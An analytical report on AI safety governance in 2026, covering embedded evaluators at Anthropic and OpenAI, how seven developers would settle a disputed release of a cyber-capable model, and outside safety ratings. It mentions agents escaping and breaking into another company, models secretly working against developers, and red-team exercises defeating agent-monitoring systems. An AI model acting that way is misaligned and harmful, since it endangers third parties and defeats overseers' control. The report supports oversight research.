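### Evaluators with a desk in the building

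In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do so. Anthropic has gone further so far. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

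Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings under this agreement. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content. METR had worse terms for its November assessment, which came from separate, earlier work. Anthropic could then redact anything that was not public.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier study a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Its terms would not satisfy the rules for a compulsory review, under which reviewers may publish anything that is not confidential.

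UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to having supervisors work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access but overstates its power. Banks cannot choose or dismiss their supervisors, who can order them to change, whereas Anthropic chose METR, which can only publish its findings.

OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors on 16 November. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but the terms are much narrower. None of the assessors can read the company's Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI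 replied that no standards exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Six of its staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the agreement's rules on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not ask merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

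The other assignments are narrower still. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a smaller task than the broad survey it had proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model as it works, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work. He also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

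ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked these projects to an accord with the White House, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. UA.News lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as the other signatories. The projects are worthwhile, and no law required most of them, but an assessor who may speak only to approved staff will mostly learn what the company already knows how to explain.

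A dispute at OpenAI shows why staff may be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. In the autumn, the company dismissed three safety researchers it suspected of passing secrets to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. All three had been closely involved in the METR investigation. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, its other employees now have a strong reason to be careful around outsiders, so assessors need a protected way to interview them in private, which METR has asked developers to provide.

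### Do insiders do it better?

Developers can reasonably object that insiders know far more about their models and can act much faster. When an OpenAI model reached the internet in September, the company's monitoring raised the alarm within 15 minutes. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident appeared about six weeks after the attack. Outsiders also spend much of their time learning how the company works. A review that delays a fix to a dangerous model could do harm.

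Releasing a model is rarely an emergency, and a developer can plan an outside review weeks in advance. The EU Code already treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most outside evaluations. Emergencies do require more speed, and a developer should not wait for METR before shutting down an agent that is attacking another company.

The claim about knowledge is only partly right. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. In October METR published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, done with a Redwood researcher, that also found weaknesses the company had not known about. Insiders understood these systems better, but they had built them and were used to them. The problem with Anthropic's August report was what the company chose to tell people, which more inside knowledge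 would not have fixed. Its staff knew that the acceleration might exceed a factor of two, but the public version made this sound less likely.

Pooled funding would help commercial testers most, because they depend on developers' fees. It would not cost much, since seven developers could match METR's $71 million in commitments by paying about $10 million each. But the developers would have to give up control over who received the money, or the testers would still depend on them as clients. METR and the government institutes would benefit more from a guaranteed right of access.

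Licensing could make evaluators more careful, because one that hid a dangerous result could lose its licence and all its clients. Financial auditors already face a similar threat. American regulators have inspected the auditors of listed companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, yet companies still choose and pay their auditors, and bad audits still happen. Qualified AI evaluators are so few that strict licensing might also exclude good ones before there was anyone to replace them. Licensing would suit the yearly compliance audits that Illinois will require from 2028 better than it would suit research into new kinds of misbehaviour, for which nobody has written a standard.

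Government testers have the best claim to see the evidence that companies will not publish. They can handle classified information about weapons, they do not compete with developers, and a legislature could give them a right of access that no company could withdraw. But they are less independent of politics. A government may press its testers to be lenient with companies it wants to stay ahead, or harsh with one it dislikes. It would therefore be better for a government institute to review METR's redacted evidence alongside METR than to replace METR.

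Developers could adopt a version of this without new legislation. Anthropic could let the Trust propose reviewers instead of only approving them, and let the UK institute or CAISI see whatever Anthropic removes from METR's reports. OpenAI could let its assessors decide whom to interview, and ask one of them to check whether the company followed its Preparedness Framework. Both companies could promise to publish the reason if they end an assessment early. These changes would not let an outsider stop a release, but the people who can stop one would hear about problems from assessors who could report them without risking their next invitation.

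## How each company would settle a disputed release

An outside evaluator can warn about a model, but usually only people inside the company can hold back its release. A hypothetical dispute shows how they might decide. A developer's evaluators test a new model on 20 simulated company networks with reasonable defences, and it breaks into nine of them without help. They conclude that it has crossed the company's threshold for cyber attack. They also find the safeguards inadequate, because the model refuses only 88% of hacking requests disguised as innocent ones. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten disguises has a 72% chance of getting at least one past the model (1 − 0.88¹⁰). The evaluators want six weeks to raise the refusal rate to 98%, which would reduce that chance to 18%.

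The head of product wants to launch in a week. A rival has just released a similar model with weaker safeguards, and customers are leaving. Both sides have the same test results but disagree about what to do.

### Google

The evaluators would first have to persuade others that the model has reached Google's critical level for cyber attack. That level depends on how much harm to expect in the world, so breaking into nine networks does not settle whether the model has reached it. Google treats a model that has reached no level as acceptable to develop and release. In biology, a model that falls just short of the critical level may still reach the tracked level beneath it and get a review, but cyber attack has no tracked level. If the head of product can persuade colleagues that the expected harm is large but not severe, the framework does not require anyone to accept the remaining risk. Google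 does not state who settles a disagreement about the level.

If the evaluators win, staff write a safety case and the "appropriate governance function" decides, which probably means the Launch Review forum. The rival's release helps the head of product more at Google DeepMind than at OpenAI or Anthropic, because Google's list of what staff can consider when assessing the remaining risk includes whether another company's model has reached the same level with less effective safeguards. The evaluators could cite another item on the list, the record of attempted misuse, since frequent attempts call for stronger safeguards. Google does not rank these considerations.

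The forum could also compromise, because the list includes the scope of a release. It might release the model to vetted security firms in a week and to everyone else six weeks later, much as Google did with Gemini 4 Argon.

Google does not say whether the forum, if it approved the full launch, would have to tell anyone who could reverse the decision. Google's chief executive and Alphabet's board could presumably reverse it. A compliance manager who agreed with the evaluators could take the matter to the board's Risk and Compliance Committee, but the evaluators have no published right to do so themselves. Google mentions "escalation procedures" without describing them, so outsiders can't tell what an overruled evaluator could do next.

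### OpenAI

The threshold would cause less trouble at OpenAI, where a model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The Safety Advisory Group would decide whether nine networks out of 20 was enough to reach High, and its chair would settle any disagreement. The group might then suggest a compromise such as narrower access, because OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to reduce the risk while disrupting the company's plans as little as possible.

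If the group backs the evaluators, the chief executive or a delegate can still reject its advice, but the Preparedness Framework requires a High model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. An executive who launches the model therefore has to maintain, against the group's advice, that 88% is good enough. OpenAI's compliance framework also requires the company to document why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning. California can enforce the compliance framework, so the executive would have to write this justification knowing that the attorney general might read it.

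The head of product could make two arguments from the rival's release. The first is that OpenAI could formally lower its requirements, but it could hardly meet its own conditions for doing so in a week. The second is that the rival has already raised the baseline risk, and the advisory group would be easier to persuade of this. Losing customers would not qualify for the framework's fast track, which is for a sudden risk of severe harm.

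Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, so news of the rejection could spread quickly. OpenAI does not say that anyone must report the rejection to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which could halt the launch, or to the full board, which could reverse the decision. An overruled evaluator could complain under the company's policy for raising concerns. But the chief executive is allowed to reject the group's advice, so the rejection alone would not violate the framework. OpenAI also does not promise to delay a launch while it investigates a complaint.

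A model that reached Critical would probably take longer. OpenAI first warned on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be Critical, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on 3 September, 27 days later. In between, OpenAI planned to have governments and independent testers examine the model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). No dispute over the release has become public, so the process may have taken this long even without one.

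### Anthropic

At Anthropic, the evaluators would have to work out which document they were relying on. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but Anthropic rates cyber abilities in tiers under its compliance framework. A finding that matters under one might therefore have no direct consequence under the other.

The Responsible Scaling Officer could still take up the dispute, because the officer approves "relevant" deployment decisions and interprets the policy. The evaluators could also argue that a model able to break into networks is better able to sabotage Anthropic's own systems, a risk the policy does cover. If the officer takes it up, the head of product has to convince both the officer and the chief executive, so the evaluators need to convince only one of them.

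In December 2026, the pause on general releases that Dario Amodei announced on 30 November would also apply to the launch. The head of product would have to show that the filters had improved enough to end the pause, and Anthropic has not published the standard they must meet.

If the head of product relied heavily on the rival's release, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the Risk Report. But a launch next week would probably fall between two reports, and Anthropic does not say whether they would have to give approval before the launch or could wait for the next report. It also does not require anyone to tell the board about such a launch, although the board could reverse the decision if it found out.

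An overruled evaluator would have better protection at Anthropic than at Google or OpenAI, at least on paper. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of its policy and not to silence them with non-disparagement clauses. But the policy has no cyber threshold, so Anthropic could release the model without breaching it. The evaluator would then be reporting a bad decision through a channel meant for breaches.

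### The other four companies

At Meta, the director of alignment and risk could not stop the chief AI officer from approving the launch. But the two set the original risk level together, so the director could make it harder to claim that the model was harmless to begin with. Meta does not say who decides if they disagree about that level.

The head of product would have less influence over the outcome at Microsoft than at the other three companies, provided Microsoft's executive officers for AI governance made the decision themselves.

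At Amazon, the chief security officer and a lawyer would hear about the result. If the company applied the moving baseline from its weapons threshold to cyber attack, it could conclude that, because of the rival's release, its model no longer offered anything materially new and so had not crossed the threshold. SpaceXAI does not state who would hear the objection, who would decide or who could reverse the decision.

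Evaluators covered by California's whistleblower rules could also report a serious danger to the attorney general. The anonymous internal channel might be too slow, because its reports have to reach directors only once a quarter. If the evaluator filed a report on the day of the decision, the directors might not see it until nearly 12 weeks after the launch.

### Who has authority over the release

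| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | "Appropriate governance function", probably the Launch Review forum | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Meta: chief AI officer, or possibly the director of alignment and risk. Microsoft: executive officers for AI governance. Amazon: "senior leadership". SpaceXAI: not stated |
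| Veto | Not stated | Advisory group: none. Foundation's committee: can halt a release | The officer, on a plain reading | Not stated |
| Board body | Risk and Compliance Committee, with no stated role in releases | Foundation's Safety and Security Committee; full board can reverse | Board and Trust, normally told afterwards | Meta and Microsoft: board oversees. Amazon and SpaceXAI: not stated |
| Internal audit | Yearly check of compliance; who does it is not stated | Legal and compliance reviews; no internal audit stated | Regular internal review; who does it is not stated | Microsoft: yes. Meta: periodic review by a governance function. Amazon and SpaceXAI: not stated |
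| Internal deployment of this model | No approval needed for the cyber risk | Needs safeguards against misaligned behaviour if large-scale | No cyber rule in the policy; covered if the model poses a much greater risk of sabotage or automated research | Microsoft: pauses development if it cannot reduce the risk. Meta: continues with safeguards. Amazon: only deployment restricted. SpaceXAI: covers development and use |
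| External review | "As needed" | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted | At the Trust's request, or for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models | Meta: "where appropriate". Microsoft: depends on the risk. Amazon: specialist testers. SpaceXAI: none promised |

The internal deployment row matters even if the evaluators get their six weeks. Google's staff could keep using the model in the meantime with no extra protection against misuse, because Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient at this level. OpenAI would require safeguards in case the model itself misbehaved. After the attack on Hugging Face, misbehaviour by the model seems the more sensible concern when the model can break into networks.

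There is little evidence on internal audit. Schuett found no public sign of it at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic in 2023. Three years later, Microsoft is the only one of the seven whose safety framework expressly provides for independent internal audit. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon have internal auditors who could take on this work, but the companies have not said that they do. OpenAI has outside auditors certify its security and relies on legal and compliance reviews for the rest. Anthropic's yearly outside check of its procedures covers some of what an internal auditor would, but the company sets the terms.

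An auditor would arrive too late to decide this dispute. But the company could argue differently during the week if the head of product knew that somebody would later ask to see the evaluators' objection, the answer to it, and the name of the person who approved the launch.

### What would change the outcome

At all seven companies, executives or their subordinates make the decision. No company promises in its published framework to postpone a launch while an evaluator's objection is unresolved, or guarantees that evaluators can put their case to directors before the launch. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also let decision-makers consider a rival's release.

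The result therefore depends heavily on which senior people agree with the evaluators. If the chief executive does, the launch presumably stops at all three companies. If the chief executive sides with the product team and the most senior safety official sides with the evaluators, the outcome differs by company. Anthropic could not launch, assuming the Responsible Scaling Officer was that official and treated the decision as covered by the policy. OpenAI could launch unless the Foundation's committee found out and stepped in. Outsiders can't tell what would happen at Google, because they don't know whether the head of safety sits on the forum or needs to consent to a launch.

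Anthropic has the stronger check inside management, but if both officials side with the product team, OpenAI has the stronger check, provided someone tells its committee in time. That committee sits outside management and can halt a release directly, whereas Anthropic's trustees would have to work through the directors they elected, which could easily take longer than a week.

In practice, the most likely result is a restricted launch, like those of Argon and Astra. The head of product would have something to announce, and the evaluators would get most of their six weeks. They would then argue about who counts as a trusted user and when to open the model to everyone, and the published documents are no clearer about who settles those questions.

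### How outside graders rate the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six categories, two of which bear directly on the dispute. Seven experts used 37 indicators of responsible conduct to give each company a letter grade in each category, and the institute averaged their grades. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, focuses on how well companies manage risk and gives each a percentage score. Its ratings date from July 2025, a year before the index, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have all replaced their frameworks since.

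| | Overall, FLI 2026 | Safety frameworks, FLI 2026 | Governance and accountability, FLI 2026 | Risk management, SaferAI 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B | 35% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | 22% |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | F (0.65) | D | F | 18% |

Both graders put Anthropic first and xAI last among these five. They disagree about Google and Meta, though by less than the overall grades suggest. SaferAI put Meta two percentage points ahead, while the institute put Google ahead by a third of a grade on both its framework and governance. Timing may explain some of the difference, because Meta's framework still had a rule to stop development at the critical level when SaferAI scored it. The institute does not grade Microsoft or Amazon, so its grades don't cover the one company that expressly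 provides for internal audit.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (SaferAI, December 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could improve a good deal by copying one another, but they would still fall well short of meeting the criteria in full.

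Counting what a framework contains can make it look stronger than it is. METR listed xAI among the nine companies whose policies had capability thresholds, and noted that xAI relied on numerical benchmarks more than most. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision at xAI, and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". Both descriptions are fair, but only the Future of Life Institute's would help predict how a dispute over a release would end.

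The institute's recommendations closely fit the invented dispute. It wants OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and it wants Google to appoint an executive risk officer, set up an independent audit and make clear who has the authority to decide. The GovAI researcher who reviewed Google's framework reached much the same conclusion. The institute mainly asks Anthropic to restore its commitment to pause, but that would not obviously help the evaluators here, because a commitment tied to the policy's present thresholds would not cover cyber attack.

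Version 2 of OpenAI's framework still commits the company to halting development at Critical. This qualifies the institute's general finding that four companies, including OpenAI, have "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. However, OpenAI had published no standard for ending such a halt when Astra reached that level.

These grades mostly measure what companies have written and disclosed. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute relied largely on public policies, research and company disclosures, along with a survey that xAI and three other companies did not answer. A company that has good internal procedures but discloses little would therefore score badly. The institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the seven experts disagreed. Some of them campaign for AI regulation,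 which may make them stricter than auditors would be.

Conduct affects some of the grades. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. A Meta evaluator who lost the argument about the launch would have good reason to care more about this conduct than about the policy's wording.

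The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so it could not take into account the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, METR's finding that Anthropic had understated its acceleration, or Anthropic's delay of its next training run. But it had advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before using them widely within the company. In November, four months after its agents had broken into another company, OpenAI described a safety review for that purpose.
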